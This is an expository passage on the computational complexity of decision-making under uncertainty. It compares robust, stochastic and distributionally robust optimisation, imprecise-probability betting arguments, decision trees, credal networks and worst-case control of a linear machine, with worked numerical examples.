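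Kasperski and Zieliński's survey reports the same pattern for other tasks. When the costs are known, choosing a fixed number of items at the lowest total cost only requires sorting. With two scenarios, minimising the worst total cost is NP-hard even for this task. For routes, a program can get as close to the optimum as the planner likes in polynomial time if the number of scenarios is fixed, but the running time of the published methods grows exponentially with that number, which limits their use. If the number of scenarios is not fixed, Kasperski and Zieliński (2018) report in *Approximating the shortest path problem with scenarios* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an approximation factor much better than the logarithm of the number of scenarios.

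If a planner picks the route with the lowest average time over $K$ equally weighted scenarios, its worst time is at most $K$ times that of the robust optimum. The route's worst time is at most the sum of its times over all scenarios. Because the route minimises the average, that sum is no larger than the robust route's sum, which is at most $K$ times the robust route's worst time. The guarantee weakens as $K$ grows, from tolerable with two scenarios to nearly useless with fifty.

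Randomising removes the NP-hardness. The route can be treated as one unit of traffic that may divide at junctions, so that $x_j$ is the share using road $j$. Minimising a bound $t$ on the total time in every scenario is then a linear program, and a computer can turn its solution into a lottery over routes. In the five-stage example, an even chance of "always upper" and "always lower" has an expected time of 15 in both scenarios. This is half the sum of the five numbers, which the lottery would achieve even if the numbers could not be split into two sets with equal sums. The traveller still has a 50% chance of a travel time of 30, so the lottery helps only someone who cares about the expected time in each scenario.

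Minimax regret is harder to approximate than either rule when the ordinary problem is NP-hard. With one scenario, the least regret is zero, and only an optimal plan attains it. A method guaranteed to come within any fixed factor of the least regret would therefore have to solve the NP-hard problem exactly.

### Decisions with a later repair

Many one-off plans allow some correction afterwards. For example, a firm may build capacity, learn the demand and then buy in whatever it is short of. In this two-stage problem, the capacity is the first-stage decision $x$ and the later purchase is the second-stage decision, called recourse. If the uncertainty consists of a short list of scenarios with probabilities, the planner can copy the second-stage variables once for each scenario and solve one linear program for the lowest expected cost. The robust rule uses the same copies but minimises an upper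 bound on the cost in every scenario instead of the average cost.

The average is much harder to compute when the demands have continuous distributions. Let customer $i$ demand $\alpha_i\xi_i$, where the $\xi_i$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let capacity be $\beta$. The expected shortfall is

$$S(\beta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\xi_i-\beta,\ 0\Big)\Big].$$

Dyer and Stougie's *Computational complexity of stochastic programming problems* (2006) argued that two-stage problems with independent uncertain parameters are #P-hard. *A Comment on "Computational Complexity of Stochastic Programming Problems"* (Hanasusanto, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) found that the proof for linear problems was wrong because it equated $1-S(\beta)$, where $S(\beta)$ is the expected shortfall at capacity $\beta$, with the volume of the part of the unit cube where demand stays within capacity.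 With $k$ customers, every demand coefficient $\alpha_i$ equal to 1 and $\beta=1$, the expected shortfall is $(k-2)/2+1/(k+1)!$, which makes the supposed volume negative for $k \geq 4$.

Their repair uses the slope of $S$. Adding a little capacity reduces the shortfall only when demand exceeds capacity, so $S$ falls at a rate equal to the probability of that event, which is 1 minus the volume. Computing $S$ precisely at two nearby capacities would therefore give the volume, which is #P-hard to compute.

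Buchheim (2026), in *On the complexity of two-stage stochastic linear optimization with small second stage*, proves that two-stage stochastic linear optimization is #P-hard even with a single random number, uniform on an interval. A small linear program can describe a polygon with exponentially many sides. Buchheim constructs such a polygon, in which each corner stands for a set of nodes in a network, and cuts off the corners whose sets contain two linked nodes. The number of sets without links, which is #P-hard to count, can be computed from the remaining area, and that area can be computed from the expected second-stage costs at a random position along the polygon. The problem becomes tractable if both the number of random quantities and the number of second-stage constraints are fixed.

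The worst case over many distributions can be far easier to compute than this average. Suppose the planner in the shortfall example knows only that each $\xi_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and has mean ½, and let $A=\sum_i\alpha_i$ be the largest possible demand, with $A\ge\beta$. For any total demand $s$ between 0 and $A$, the shortfall $\max(s-\beta,0)$ is at most $s(A-\beta)/A$, with equality at $s=0$ and $s=A$. Average demand is $A/2$, so the expected shortfall is at most $(A-\beta)/2$. It reaches this bound when there is a probability of ½ that all customers demand their maximum and a probability of ½ that they all demand nothing.

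Dropping the assumption of independence made the calculation easy but the answer very pessimistic. With 100 customers, each $\alpha_i=1$ and a capacity of 60, the worst expected shortfall is 20. If the demands are independent, the expected shortfall is about 0.0002. Someone with good reason to believe in independence would therefore not want the solution to the robust planner's easier problem.

Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, extended this kind of calculation to sets that restrict the mean and covariance of the uncertain quantities, and showed that efficient algorithms exist for a wide range of cost functions. Delage (2015), in *Going Beyond 1st and 2nd Moment Constraints in the DRSP*, gave a more general theorem, with conditions under which a cutting-plane algorithm runs in polynomial time.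 Such an algorithm repeatedly solves a simplified problem and adds a constraint that the solution violates. The possible values must form a closed, bounded, convex set, and the functions whose averages the planner restricts must be convex and quick to evaluate. The theorem also places conditions on the cost function.

### Scarf's order

Kuhn and colleagues trace distributionally robust optimisation to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a shop that must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Let the shop order $q$ units at a cost of $c$ each and sell them at a price $r$, with unsold units worth nothing. If demand is $D$, sales are $\min(q,D)=\tfrac12(q+D-|q-D|)$. The average of $|q-D|$ can't exceed the square root of the average of $(q-D)^2$, which is $\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2$ for demand with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Expected profit is therefore at least

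$$\frac r2\Big(q+\mu-\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}\Big)-cq.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the order

$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{r-c}{c}}-\sqrt{\frac{c}{r-c}}\right).$$

With a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 20, a unit cost of 1 and a price of 5, the order is $100+10(2-0.5)=115$, and the guaranteed expected profit is 360. A demand of 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2 has the required mean and variance and yields exactly 360. Under that distribution, one more unit beyond 90 costs 1 and sells for 5 with probability 0.2, so every order between 90 and 140 earns the same. This is the least favourable distribution, and as in the two-action example it leaves the Bayesian indifferent. No order can guarantee more than 360. (When the margin is thin and demand varies widely, the guaranteed profit can be negative, and the shop should then order nothing.)

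A Bayesian who knows that demand is normal orders enough to cover it with probability $(r-c)/r=0.8$, which is about 117 units. Under the normal distribution, this order has an expected profit of 372.0 and Scarf's has 371.9, so the shop loses almost nothing here by ignoring the shape of the distribution. The robust order can also be larger than the Bayesian one. At a price of 20, Scarf's formula gives 141 and the normal distribution gives 133, because the worst case now includes a small chance of very high demand and each lost sale costs more.

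### Sets built from data

Kuhn and colleagues point out that specifying only a mean and a variance allows distributions that ample data would rule out. Much of the work they survey therefore considers every distribution within a chosen distance of the distribution of the observed data. This distance can shrink as data accumulate, and when it is zero the problem is an ordinary stochastic program.

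The Wasserstein distance, a popular choice, measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. If the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit that the uncertain quantities move, then moving probability an average distance of $\rho$ raises the expected loss by at most $L\rho$. The worst expected loss within radius $\rho$ is therefore at most the average loss over the data plus $L\rho$. Computing this bound requires only that average and a value for $L$. The bound can be loose when the possible values have limits, because there may be no worse values to move probability to. In general, finding the worst-case expectation means optimising over infinitely many variables. Much of the survey concerns duality results that replace this problem with a finite convex one or a cautious approximation.

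The survey's main subject is single-stage problems, and recourse makes the worst case harder. Poss and colleagues cite a proof of NP-hardness for two-stage robust problems without any whole-number variables, which uses a set of the form

$$\mathcal U=\Big\{u:\ -1\le u_i\le1,\ \ \sum_i a_iu_i=0\Big\}.$$

Such a set is difficult even when the repair cost is simple. Let $u_i$ be the surplus or shortage at depot $i$, and let correcting it cost $|u_i|$, which a linear program can express. With $n$ depots, the worst total cost is $n$ only if every $u_i$ is 1 or −1 and the weighted sum is still zero, which again requires dividing the numbers $a_i$ into two groups with equal sums. The planner must maximise a convex function over a polyhedron. The maximum lies at a corner, and there may be exponentially many corners. An approximate answer is easy here, because some corner has every $u_i$ except perhaps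 one at an extreme and so costs at least $n-1$.

Other two-stage problems have no such shortcut. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) proves that the distributionally robust version is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small. This holds even without a first-stage decision, when the uncertain quantities are binary and the recourse is a linear program.

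Poss and colleagues place the two-stage robust problem in coNP when all decisions are continuous and the uncertainty set is a fixed polyhedron. With whole-number first-stage decisions, the problem rises to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and with whole-number recourse it is at least as hard as problems at the third level. If the plan changes the uncertainty set, as when paying for a survey narrows an interval, some versions with unbounded whole-number decisions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance.

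A compromise is to prepare $K$ backup plans in advance and choose among them once the uncertainty has resolved. Poss and colleagues show that the problem never gets easier as $K$ grows, at least for uncertainty sets that don't depend on the plan. They also cite an exception for problems with uncertain costs and no first-stage decision. These problems are easy with $K$ backups if the ordinary problem is easy and $K$ is at least its number of variables.

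### Averages from samples

For exact answers, the continuous two-stage robust problem belongs to a lower complexity class than its expected-cost counterpart, since an algorithm with a #P oracle can solve every problem in coNP. In practice the expected-cost problem is often easier, because planners can estimate an average by sampling. Sample average approximation draws $N$ outcomes from the distribution, treats them as equally likely scenarios, and finds the plan with the lowest average loss across them.

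The number of samples needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose losses lie in a range of width $B$ and there are $M$ possible plans. The chance that one plan's sample average misses its true average by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $2e^{-N\varepsilon^2/(2B^2)}$. Adding these chances over all the plans shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate is within $\varepsilon/2$ if

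$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}.$$

The plan that performs best on the sample is then within $\varepsilon$ of the true optimum. For 100 yes-or-no decisions there are $2^{100}$ plans, and limiting the error to 5 per cent of the range with 99 per cent confidence takes about 60,000 samples. The formula does not include the number of random quantities. For continuous plans, a fine grid gives a similar bound if small changes in the plan cause limited changes in the loss. In that bound, $\ln M$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of decision variables.

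This is consistent with the #P-hardness results. Each further decimal place of accuracy requires 100 times as many samples, and with a fixed recourse matrix Hanasusanto and colleagues prove hardness only for exponentially small errors. *A Unified Framework for Multistage and Multilevel Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021) summarises work from 2016 as showing that even approximate solution by sampling is #P-hard. If that summary refers to this theorem, it is too strong for fixed recourse, because the theorem does not cover a planner who needs two or three reliable digits.

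Hanasusanto and colleagues have a stronger result for problems in which the coefficients of the second-stage decisions are random. For these problems, it is NP-hard to achieve even an error that shrinks only polynomially with problem size. Sampling would achieve such an error if the losses stayed within a modest range, so the hard cases presumably involve rare outcomes with enormous losses.

Plain sampling handles rare disasters badly even in much simpler problems. Suppose one plan loses 10 million with probability one in a million and nothing otherwise, while another always loses 5. The safe plan is better, because the risky plan has an expected loss of 10. But a sample of 10,000 outcomes misses the disaster 99 per cent of the time, and the risky plan then appears to have no loss. The bound reflects this through $B$, which is now 10 million. Drawing disasters more often and reducing their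 weight to compensate can solve the problem, but the planner has to know where to look for them. A robust planner whose set includes the disaster doesn't depend on sampling it, though finding the worst case may be hard.

Sampling also requires a distribution to sample from. If the sample comes from historical data, the planner can't simply draw more outcomes when 60,000 turn out to be too few. The plan that looks best on a small sample is often one that happened to do unusually well on that sample, so its loss there tends to be lower than its true loss. Kuhn and colleagues give this bias, which some researchers call the optimiser's curse, as one reason for using a set of distributions instead of a single one.

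The sample can also grow quickly when a plan has more than two stages. To judge a decision midway, the planner needs a separate set of sampled continuations for every history that could have led to it. With 100 samples at each of five stages, the scenario tree has 10 billion paths.

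## Bundles of bets, decision trees and probability networks

Many decisions consist of smaller ones, such as which of twenty bets to accept. Someone who maximises expected money can judge each bet separately, because the expected value of a bundle is the sum of the bets' expected values. This holds even when the same event settles all of them. The robust rule has no such shortcut, because the model that is worst for one bet may be good for another. If $U_i(m)$ is the expected value of bet $i$ under model $m$, then

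$$\min_m\sum_i U_i(m)\ \ge\ \sum_i\min_m U_i(m).$$

The two sides are equal only if one model is worst for every bet, as happens when the bets depend on separate unknowns that can vary freely.

### Two bets and a sure gain

The gap between the two sides matters in an argument from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). Let H be a proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses \$10 if H is true and wins \$15 otherwise. Bet B wins \$15 if H is true and loses \$10 otherwise. A bookmaker offers A and then immediately offers B. The decision maker knows in advance that both offers are coming and learns nothing about H in between. Accepting both bets yields \$5 for certain.

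If H has probability $p$, A has an expected value of $15-25p$ and B has an expected value of $25p-10$. Anyone with a single probability for H accepts at least one of them, because A is worth taking when $p$ is below 0.6 and B when $p$ is above 0.4. Suppose the evidence supports only a range for $p$, from 0.1 to 0.8. The lowest expected value of A is then −5, at $p=0.8$, and the lowest for B is −7.5, at $p=0.1$. A robust decision maker who judges each bet separately rejects both and gives up the \$5 that the two together guarantee. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, and he lists Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that permit it.

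Elga considers several repairs. The decision maker could bet as if $p$ were 0.45, the midpoint of the range, and would then accept both bets. But she would have to value a ticket that pays \$100 if H is true at exactly \$45, and people adopt imprecise probabilities because they doubt that evidence can determine such an exact figure. Another repair requires anyone who rejects A to accept B afterwards. Elga objects that for someone who cares only about money, rejecting B has the same consequences whether or not she has already rejected A, so it can't be rational in one case and irrational in the other. He concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

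The robust rule does secure the \$5 if the decision maker applies it to whole bundles. Accepting neither bet guarantees 0, A alone −5, B alone −7.5 and both 5. She can also decide on one bet at a time, provided she looks ahead and counts the bets she already holds. If she has already accepted A, adding B raises her guarantee from −5 to 5, so she would accept B. If she has rejected A, she would reject B too and end with 0. She foresees this and accepts A. Either way, she has to consider the bets together, and $n$ bets form $2^n$ bundles.

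### Finding the best bundle

No method can avoid this search in general unless every NP problem has a fast solution. The proof uses Partition, the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, which was also used to prove that robust routes are hard to find. Let the numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ add up to $2K$. Bet $i$ wins $a_i$ if H is true and loses $a_i$ otherwise. The decision maker already stands to lose $K$ if H is true and gain $K$ otherwise, perhaps because H means rain and rain hurts her business. She considers only two probability functions, one giving H a probability of ¾ and the other ¼.

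If she accepts the bets in a set $S$, her overall position pays $T$ if H is true and $-T$ otherwise, where

$$T=\sum_{i\in S}a_i-K.$$

Its expected value is $T/2$ under one function and $-T/2$ under the other, so the worst case is $-|T|/2$. The best possible guarantee is 0, which she can reach only if the accepted stakes add up to exactly $K$. A fast program for the robust rule would therefore solve Partition quickly too.

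With stakes of 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3, the exposure is 14 and the bets of 9 and 5 cancel it. For someone who has a single probability $p$ and maximises expected money, a bet with stake $a_i$ is worth $(2p-1)a_i$. He accepts all five bets if $p$ is above ½ and none if it is below. He can ignore his existing exposure because it adds the same amount to the expected value of every bundle.

Randomising makes the robust problem easy again. Let $x_i$ be the probability of accepting bet $i$, $v_{ik}$ the bet's expected value under probability function $k$, and $e_k$ the expected value of the existing exposure. The decision maker solves the linear program

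$$\max_{t,\,x}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad e_k+\sum_i v_{ik}x_i\ge t\ \text{ for each } k,\qquad 0\le x_i\le 1.$$

In the example, tossing a fair coin to choose between all five bets and none gives an expected value of 0 under both functions. As with the randomised routes, the guarantee covers only the expected value, so she can still win or lose 14 after the toss.

Rounding a solution of the linear program also gives a good bundle without randomising. With two probability functions, the program has an optimal solution in which at most one $x_i$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, because $n+1$ constraints hold with equality at a corner of the feasible region and at most two of them can be the constraints on $t$. One such solution takes the 9 and five-sevenths of the 7. Rounding up to the whole 7 gives $T=2$ and a worst case of −1, against an optimum of 0. In general, rounding reduces the guarantee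 by no more than the expected value of one bet, so the loss is minor when there are many small bets. If the stakes are small whole numbers, a program can find the exact optimum quickly by tabulating which totals are reachable.

### A bookmaker with small stakes

In *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality*, Lingamneni (2013) uses a reduction that none of these remedies can overcome to argue that valuing bets non-linearly, so that a bundle need not be worth the sum of its parts, generally makes the decision intractable. The events are logically independent. His example is whether he will eat falafel for lunch on each day of January, which has over two billion possible combinations. A bookmaker offers $n$ bets. Each costs \$1 and pays \$$(n+1)$ if a statement about three of the events is true, such as "falafel on the 1st and the 2nd but not on the 3rd".

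Suppose the decision maker has no idea how likely the events are, so she allows each a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. Under the robust rule, she buys a bundle only if it makes a profit in every possible outcome. If some outcome makes all $n$ statements false, every bundle loses money there, so she buys nothing. If no such outcome exists, buying all the bets costs \$$n$ and returns at least \$$(n+1)$. She therefore buys bets exactly when at least one of the statements must be true, which is NP-hard to determine.

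A lottery over bundles doesn't help here, because an outcome that makes every statement false also defeats every lottery. The linear program would need one constraint for each outcome, and there are exponentially many outcomes. Tabulating totals doesn't help either, because the stakes are already small.

An expected-money maximiser who knows the probability of each statement judges the bets one by one. If the events are independent and each has probability ½, every statement has probability ⅛ and each bet is worth $(n+1)/8-1$. The maximiser buys all the bets if there are more than seven and otherwise gains nothing by buying any. Lingamneni acknowledges that this assumes the probabilities of such statements are quick to obtain. His construction also requires very wide probability ranges. With 99 bets, the lower limits must be under 1 per cent, or a single bet might look attractive. He does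 not think this matters much, because the required limits shrink far more slowly than the number of outcomes grows.

He draws a dilemma from the reduction. He proposes that a decision rule can bind rational people only if a polynomial-time algorithm can carry it out. Expected-utility maximisation meets this test for these bets, but it doesn't direct someone with imprecise probabilities to take a sure gain. The robust rule does, but it fails the test. He doesn't accept shortcuts that usually work as a solution, since a hostile bookmaker could offer the bets on which a shortcut fails. Unlike Elga, he keeps imprecise probabilities. He suggests that an ordinary person should apply the robust rule to small problems, perhaps with up to 16 states, and he accepts that the boundary of rationality is vague.

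### Expected utility has hard problems too

Maximising expected money is the easiest version of expected-utility maximisation, so comparing the robust rule with it favours the Bayesian. Suppose the stakes are again 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3, H has a known probability of ½, and the decision maker is mildly risk-averse. Her utility for a final position of $x$ is $x-cx^2$, where $c$ is small enough that more money is always better. Her position pays $T$ or $-T$ with equal probability, so her expected utility is $-cT^2$. To maximise it, she must bring $T$ as close to zero as possible, which again requires solving Partition. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on having a set of probability functions, and any rule that rewards hedging can produce it.

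Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proves a much more general result. A decision maker makes $n$ separate choices, each from a short menu of lotteries with known probabilities. When the utility function treats the $n$ payoffs as interchangeable and NP-hard problems have no fast solution, expected-utility maximisation is tractable only if utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each payoff. An investor who cares only about total income can therefore maximise expected utility in polynomial time only if she is risk-neutral.

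The case where utility is the highest of the $n$ payoffs shows how the proof works. One clause is drawn at random from a list of clauses such as "$v_1$ or not $v_2$", each containing two variables. For each variable, the decision maker picks one of two lotteries. The "true" lottery pays 1 if the drawn clause contains the variable, and the "false" lottery pays 1 if the clause contains its negation. The highest payoff is 1 exactly when her picks make the drawn clause true, so her expected utility is the share of clauses her picks satisfy. Finding the largest possible share is NP-hard.

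When utility is a sum of separate terms, the decision maker can make each choice without considering the others. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing, and experimenters have often observed it. Camara finds that expected-utility maximisation can be tractable even with limited interaction between choices if payoffs are not assumed to be interchangeable, though this result relies on a stronger hardness conjecture. For example, a consumer might plan purchases of sunscreen and winter coats for each place she could live, then choose where to live.

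Hardness results concern the worst instances, which may be rare. Camara responds to this objection in *Tractable Choice* with an algorithm that finds the best option within a minute on 99 per cent of problems and a worse one on the rest. The algorithm may be sensible, but it doesn't maximise expected utility, since the standard definition requires the best choice every time. He also proves, again under a hardness conjecture, that for many objectives no tractable way of choosing can both maximise the expectation of some utility function and guarantee a fixed fraction of the best attainable value. Tractable methods that violate the expected-utility axioms can guarantee half of that value. Lingamneni's test would therefore exclude much of expected-utility theory along with the robust rule.

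Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, call Savage's framework intractable in most decision situations. They object that it requires people to rank every available option. Ten goods form 1,024 bundles, which they say could require 102,247,563 pairwise comparisons. That figure is the number of ways to rank ten items with ties allowed. The 1,024 bundles form 523,776 pairs, and finding the best bundle takes only 1,023 comparisons.

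Their stronger argument is that many decisions contain the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem of choosing the most valuable combination of items under a weight limit. In an experiment they describe, participants had five minutes to solve instances with 10 to 12 items. About 77 per cent found the best selection in the easiest instances and about 7 per cent in the hardest. They also argue that someone who merely acts "as if" she maximised utility can't avoid the problem, because making the optimal choices amounts to solving it.

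This is a difficulty for Savage, but it does not favour the robust rule. A knapsack problem with known values and weights involves no uncertainty about models, so both rules require the same search. Bossaerts and colleagues include Gilboa and Schmeidler's preferences among the theories that assume optimal choice. Bossaerts's later review, *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reports that people facing such problems neither follow rational decision theory nor simply avoid the problems.

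### Decision trees

A decision tree represents a problem in which choices come in sequence. Each branching point is a choice or a chance event, and each complete path ends in a payoff. With a single probability function, dynamic programming finds the best plan by working back from the ends of the tree, in time proportional to the tree's size. Decision theorists call this backward induction.

Fargier, Jeantet and Spanjaard, in *Resolute Choice in Sequential Decision Problems with Multiple Priors*, show how it can fail under the robust rule. One-third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. After a fair coin toss, the decision maker bets on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. She can bet on red or black after heads, and on red or yellow after tails. Suppose a correct bet pays 0.9 on red and 1 on black or yellow.

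After heads, red guarantees an expected payoff of 0.3 and black guarantees nothing, because the urn may contain no black balls. The same reasoning favours red after tails. Backward induction therefore selects red in both cases, with a guarantee of 0.3. But a plan to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails wins with probability

$$\tfrac12P(\text{black})+\tfrac12P(\text{yellow})=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac13$$

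whatever the urn contains. Backward induction misses this plan because it assumes an urn without black balls after heads and one without yellow balls after tails, although there is only one urn.

The decision maker benefits from the better plan only if she commits to it before the toss and sticks to it afterwards, which philosophers call resolute choice. Once the coin has landed heads, she would rather switch to red, because black now guarantees nothing. Fargier and colleagues assume that she sticks to her plan and ask how hard it is to find the best one.

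They prove that even evaluating a given plan is NP-hard. The proof starts from a logical formula with $m$ clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. A chance event with $m$ equally likely branches selects a clause. The branch then reveals in turn whether each of the clause's three variables is true. The payoff is 1 on the one path that makes the clause false and 0 on the other seven. Each variable is true with some unknown probability between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and that probability is the same wherever the variable appears in the tree.

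The lowest expected payoff is 0 exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. With known probabilities, the expected payoff is the average of $m$ products of three numbers each. The tree contains no choices, so randomising can't help. Randomising does help with skew-symmetric bilinear utility, another extension of expected utility for which backward induction fails. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, prove that finding the best deterministic plan under this model is NP-hard, while finding the best randomised plan takes polynomial time.

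Backward induction still works if the probabilities at each chance event can take their worst values independently of those at other events. The computer then solves one small linear program at each event. In tests by Fargier and colleagues, this took 43 seconds on such trees with about two million nodes. For other trees, their method keeps every plan that no other plan beats under all the probability functions, and compares worst cases only at the end. On trees with 2,047 nodes and five random variables, this took about a second when each probability was uncertain by 0.01. When each was uncertain by 0.5, the method had to keep hundreds of plans, so it exceeded the 1,000-second limit.

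### Probability networks

A tree quickly becomes too large when there are many variables. A Bayesian network is more compact, with a node for each variable, arrows to it from the variables it directly depends on (its parents), and a table of its probabilities for each combination of the parents' values. A credal network replaces the probabilities in the tables with sets, such as "between 0.2 and 0.4", and choosing one distribution from every set gives one model. Fargier and colleagues suggest credal networks as a richer way to describe what a decision maker knows, but warn that richer descriptions are likely to make the computation harder.

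Bossaerts and colleagues cite proofs that even in Bayesian networks, computing probabilities is NP-hard in general, both exactly and approximately. This is because nodes can act as logic gates. If fair coin flips set the inputs of a logical formula, the probability that its output is true equals the share of input combinations that satisfy it, and counting those combinations is #P-hard.

In a credal network, some inputs can have any probability from 0 to 1. The output's probability is linear in each of these when the others are fixed, so it reaches its maximum at some setting where they are all 0 or 1. Finding the maximum requires searching these settings and counting over the remaining inputs. This is the same NP$^{\text{PP}}$ problem as finding a plan that succeeds with at least a given probability. Deciding whether the output reaches a required probability under every model is a coNP$^{\text{PP}}$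 problem.

Computing a probability takes polynomial time in a Bayesian network without loops and with small tables. Lingamneni mentions such networks as one source of the probabilities his expected-money maximiser needs. Credal networks can be hard even without loops. For example, suppose a signal starts on line 1 or line 2 with equal probability and passes through $n$ relays, staying on its line unless it is lost. At relay $i$, an unknown event determines which line is faulty. A signal on the faulty line survives with probability $2^{-a_i}$, and a signal on the other line always survives. The events are independent, and each can have any probability.

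Let the numbers $a_i$ again add up to $2K$, and let $S$ be the total for the relays where line 1 is faulty. The signal's probability of surviving is

$$\tfrac12\,2^{-S}+\tfrac12\,2^{-(2K-S)},$$

which is lowest when $S=K$. With the numbers 3, 2 and 1, the lowest value is 1/8, reached by making line 1 faulty only at the relay with the 3, or only at the other two. Every unequal split gives at least 5/32. The lowest survival probability therefore reveals whether an equal split exists, and computing it is NP-hard. (For numbers with many digits, dividing each exponent by $K$ and rounding the probabilities suitably keeps the tables short.) If the events have known probabilities, a computer only has to follow the chance of a surviving signal on each line from one relay to the next.

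A weaker notion of independence can make some of these problems easier. Under ordinary independence, each model must use the same probability whatever happens elsewhere, just as the urn has the same contents after heads and after tails. Epistemic irrelevance requires only that learning the value of an irrelevant variable leave the bounds on a probability unchanged. The probability itself may change within those bounds. This allows more models, so the worst case can be worse. But if every node has at most one parent, a computer can find the worst case by working through the network one node at a time.

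For example, a machine is faulty with probability 0.1. A sensor switches on with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound. If the sensor is on, a warning light comes on with a probability between 0.6 and 1. If the sensor is off, the light stays off. The operator sees that the light is on and wants to know the lowest possible probability that the machine is faulty.

1. Guess a value $\mu$ for the answer. Consider a bet that counts only if the light is on, and then pays $1-\mu$ if the machine is faulty and $-\mu$ if it is sound. Its lowest expected value is zero when the guess is right.
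2. Work back from the light to the machine. A faulty machine makes the payoff positive, so use the lowest probability of light, $0.9\times0.6=0.54$. A sound machine makes it negative, so use the highest, $0.2\times1=0.2$.
3. Average over the machine's condition to get $0.1\times0.54\,(1-\mu)-0.9\times0.2\,\mu$. Raise the guess if this is positive and lower it if it is negative.

The answer is about 0.23. Under ordinary independence, the light has the same unknown probability $q$ of responding to the sensor whether or not the machine is faulty, so $q$ cancels and the probability of a fault is exactly 1/3.

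In a larger tree, each branch passes the lowest and highest probabilities of its observations back to its parent, for each value the parent might have. The parent multiplies these across its branches and solves small linear programs where its own probabilities are uncertain. The work for each guess grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Each guess halves the remaining range, so ten guesses narrow it about a thousandfold. The result is also a valid lower bound under ordinary independence, because the larger set contains all the original models. An operator who suspects that a failing power supply affects both the machine and the light has reason to prefer 0.23 anyway.

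## Controlling a machine with linear dynamics

Controlling a machine over many steps takes almost no more computation under the worst-case rule than when minimising the average penalty, provided the machine is linear and the penalty is quadratic in the state and the control input. A machine is linear if its next state is a weighted sum of its current state, the control input and a disturbance.

The simplest example sets every coefficient to 1. Let $x_t$ be a cart's distance from its mark, $u_t$ the push that the controller applies, and $w_t$ a gust of wind:

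$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad \text{cost of each step}=x_t^2+u_t^2.$$

### Random gusts and worst gusts

The linear-quadratic controller treats the gusts as independent random numbers with mean 0 and, here, variance 1. It minimises the average cost. Suppose that starting from $x$ costs $px^2$ in the long run, apart from a constant due to the noise. The controller then picks $u$ to minimise $u^2+p(x+u)^2$. The best push is $-\frac{p}{1+p}x$, and this part of the cost comes to $\frac{p}{1+p}x^2$. Adding the current $x^2$ gives an equation for $p$, which engineers call a Riccati equation:

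$$p=1+\frac{p}{1+p}.$$

Its positive solution is $p=1.618$, and the feedback gain (the push per unit of distance) is 0.618. Random gusts add $p$ to the expected cost of each step regardless of the push, so their variance doesn't affect the gain.

The H-infinity controller uses no probabilities for the gusts. The designer picks a level $\gamma$ and requires that, for a cart starting on its mark, the total cost never exceed $\gamma^2$ times the sum of the squared gusts. Each possible sequence of gusts counts as a separate model, so the set of models is infinite. The designer can treat the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the gusts to maximise the total of $x_t^2+u_t^2-\gamma^2w_t^2$.

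After a push, the opponent maximises $p(x+u+w)^2-\gamma^2w^2$. If $p<\gamma^2$, the maximum is $q(x+u)^2$, where $q=p/(1-p/\gamma^2)$. The controller then solves the same problem as before with $q$ in place of $p$, so $p=1+q/(1+q)$. Written in matching form, the two Riccati equations are

$$p=1+\frac{1}{1/p+1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad p=1+\frac{1}{1/p+(1-1/\gamma^2)}.$$

The two equations differ in only one coefficient, which falls from 1 to 0.8 when $\gamma^2=5$, giving $p=1.725$ and a gain of 0.725. *Interplay Between Game Theory and Control Theory* (2020) gives the general version, in which the same subtraction changes one matrix. For a machine with $n$ state variables, the number of operations per update is roughly proportional to $n^3$ for either equation.

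The condition $p<\gamma^2$ has no counterpart in the linear-quadratic problem. The opponent incurs a penalty of $\gamma^2w^2$ for a large gust $w$, which adds about $pw^2$ to later costs, so if $p$ exceeded $\gamma^2$ the opponent would gain from ever larger gusts. For the cart, the condition holds only when $\gamma^2$ is above 2, and no controller can achieve a lower level.

A designer has to search for the lowest achievable level by testing values of $\gamma$, raising $\gamma$ if the condition fails and lowering it if the condition holds. Doyle, Glover and colleagues (1989) point out in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* that even evaluating a given controller's worst case needs such a search, whereas its average cost follows from a linear equation.

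| $\gamma^2$ | $p$ | Gain | Average cost per step with random gusts | Highest ratio of total cost to squared gusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear-quadratic) | 1.618 | 0.618 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 5 | 1.725 | 0.725 | 1.65 | 2.90 |
| 3 | 1.823 | 0.823 | 1.73 | 2.48 |
| Limit at 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

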